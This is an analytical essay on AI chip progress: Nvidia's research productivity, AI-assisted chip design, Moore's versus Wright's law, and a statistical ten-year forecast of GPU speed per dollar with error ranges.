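Bloom and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate of how Nvidia's research productivity has changed. If skilled wages rose about 4 percent a year, the 3.5-fold increase in research spending over four years bought three times the research effort. Speed per dollar has recently grown at close to its average rate since 2007, so research productivity has fallen to about a third of its earlier level. This probably overstates the decline, for the same reason as the Intel figure. Nvidia now also develops CPUs, networks and a great deal of software, and some of its recent research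 will only improve later chips.

Bigger markets fund more engineering, but each gain also costs more, so sustained progress depends on which grows faster. If Nvidia's revenue stopped growing, the company could still raise research spending from 8 percent of revenue back to 20 percent, a 2.5-fold increase. If each year's progress requires 7 percent more effort than the last, as it did under Moore's law, and wages rise 4 percent a year, that increase would cover the rising costs for about nine years. If spending has to keep growing at Nvidia's recent 37 percent a year, it would cover them for about three.

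Demand has grown faster than research costs so far, unlike in a mature industry. But customers buy new GPUs partly because they are much better than the old ones. If improvement slowed, customers would have less reason to replace their chips, and research funding would shrink when it was needed most.

### AI systems that help design chips

Research would become cheaper if AI systems did more of it. The best-known attempt is in floorplanning, which means deciding where to put a chip's memory blocks and other large parts. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program had learned to do this by trial and error. It placed the blocks one at a time, then received a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. In under six hours it produced layouts that, by Google's measurements, matched or beat those of human experts on power, speed and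 area. Google used the program for its TPUs.

Other researchers could not confirm the result. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. It generally did worse than human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to Google's paper in 2023 and removed the warning the next year after an investigation.

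That settled whether the paper could stand, but not how much the method improves on good commercial tools. The strongest evidence for the method is that Google kept using it. Even the gains Google reports are small compared with a doubling of performance. On the parts the program placed, wires were 3.2 percent shorter than in human layouts in one TPU generation and 6.2 percent shorter in the next.

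Nvidia used a similar technique to design adders and related circuits, and reported that a 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool. The H100 contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found unneeded bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The companies made these measurements themselves and did not report how much faster or cheaper a whole chip became.

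AI tools could still help by saving engineers' time. If research productivity in chips keeps halving every ten years, tools that double each engineer's output every decade would let a workforce of constant size maintain the pace of progress. That is a modest requirement for tools that are improving quickly. But manufacturing a design still takes months, and faster design work doesn't make transistors cheaper or memory faster.

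### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to choose what drives it. In its general form, Moore's law makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*),

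where *B* and *w* are constants for each product. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, *w* is 0.32.

The two laws can describe the same history. If cumulative production grows 40 percent a year, a product with *w* = 0.32 gets about 10 percent cheaper each year, which is the kind of steady decline over time that Moore's law describes.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, chemicals, solar panels and beer. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They attributed the similar results to production having grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. One formula that combined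 the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. They also found that many ordinary products get cheaper exponentially, and that computing is unusual only in how fast it does so.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Epoch AI's sales data imply that buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. If spending stayed at the 2025 level, cumulative production, measured in dollars spent since the start of 2023, would double in under two years, then take almost four years to double again, then more than seven. Progress would slow accordingly under Wright's law but continue as before under Moore's law.

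We can't yet tell from the data whether AI chips follow Moore's law or Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the two laws give equally accurate forecasts when production grows at a constant rate. Wright's law is more accurate only if production has fluctuated a lot, and AI chip sales have risen almost without interruption. Cheaper products also sell more, so falling costs may be causing production to grow, rather than the other way around.

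### Error bars for a trend

The industry roadmap that predicted 20-gigahertz processors gave single figures for each year, with no indication of how wrong they might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around such a forecast should be. They model the logarithm of a product's cost as a random walk:

this year's value = last year's value + average yearly change + a random shock.

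A bad year shifts the whole future path, whereas a line drawn through past data assumes that cost will return to the old trend. The variance of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of data, is then

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term grows because shocks pile up. The second comes from not knowing the true average change, and it dominates when the record is shorter than the forecast.

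Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes errors larger. With *θ* measuring how strongly one year's shock carries over to the next, the variance becomes *K*² × *A* / (1 + *θ*²), where

*A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past trends predict progress in 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each from only six years of data. Forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicted when its parameter *θ* was 0.63. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast. They had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data did not show a clear improvement. One of these, nuclear power, became more expensive. The results therefore apply to technologies that had already shown improvement.

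They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement.

### A ten-year forecast for AI chips

FP16 speed per dollar of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs grew 41 percent a year over the 18 years to 2025. Farmer and Lafond's formulas turn this into a forecast for 2035:

1. The logarithm of 1.41 is 0.344. Ten years of that is 3.44, so the middle forecast is a gain of e^3.44, or about 31 times.
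2. The typical shock *K* is 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.344, or 0.28.
3. With *τ* = 10, *m* = 18 and *θ* = 0.63, *A* / (1 + *θ*²) is 27.9. The standard deviation is 0.28 × √27.9, or 1.48.
4. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from 1.0 to 5.9 in logarithms. That is a gain of between 2.7 and about 360 times.

Other records give different answers:

| Record used | Yearly growth | Middle forecast for 2035 | 90% range |
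|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs, FP16, 18 years | 41% | 31× | 2.7× to 360× |
| Nvidia GPUs, FP32, 18 years | 31% | 15× | 2× to 105× |
| AI chips sold, bit-operations, about 3 years | 40% | 29× | 0.7× to 1,200× |

The last row uses the total growth in Epoch AI's series, from its first quarter to its last. Its middle forecast is almost the same as the first row's, but its range is wide enough to include chips getting worse, because three years of data is too little to estimate the trend precisely. The FP32 row is probably the best guide of the three, because it leaves out the move to shorter number formats. All three use peak speeds, and the highest gains would probably run into the limits on energy per operation.

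### Would the method have caught the microprocessor's slowdown?

By Thompson's figures, microprocessor performance per dollar grew 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004. The same calculation, done in 2004, would have given a middle forecast of a 34-fold gain by 2013, with a 90 percent range from 2-fold to 600-fold. The actual gain was about fourfold, which was within the range but about an eighth of the middle forecast. The method would have put the chance of a gain that small or smaller at about one in nine.

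Past trends predicted single-core speed less well. A forecast based on its 1986–2003 record gives a 95 percent range for 2025 that starts at a 17-fold gain since 2003, and the actual gain was between 12- and 22-fold. The forecast uses a random walk, which assumes many separate shocks that partly cancel, but the end of Dennard scaling reduced growth every year for two decades.

### Which history to compare AI chips with

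The comparison with microprocessors depends heavily on the years chosen, because their rapid growth lasted until 2004 and then slowed suddenly. They are a precedent for both patterns, but only a single example of each because they are one technology.

Farmer and Lafond's technologies are a broader group, but few of them resemble AI chips. The cost of an FP16 operation has fallen about 29 percent a year. Only five of the 53 technologies got cheaper at about that rate or faster: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The costs of the other 48 fell by at most about 11 percent a year. A forecaster who groups AI chips with those 48 should expect their growth to slow towards that pace. Grouping them with the fastest five gives more reason for optimism but relies on little data.

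The formula also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue, but some sources of the GPUs' gains are nearly used up. If manufacturing kept improving at its recent pace and everything else added only one doubling, the gain over a decade would be about fivefold. The FP16 forecast puts the chance of a gain that small at only about one in nine, and the real chance is probably higher.
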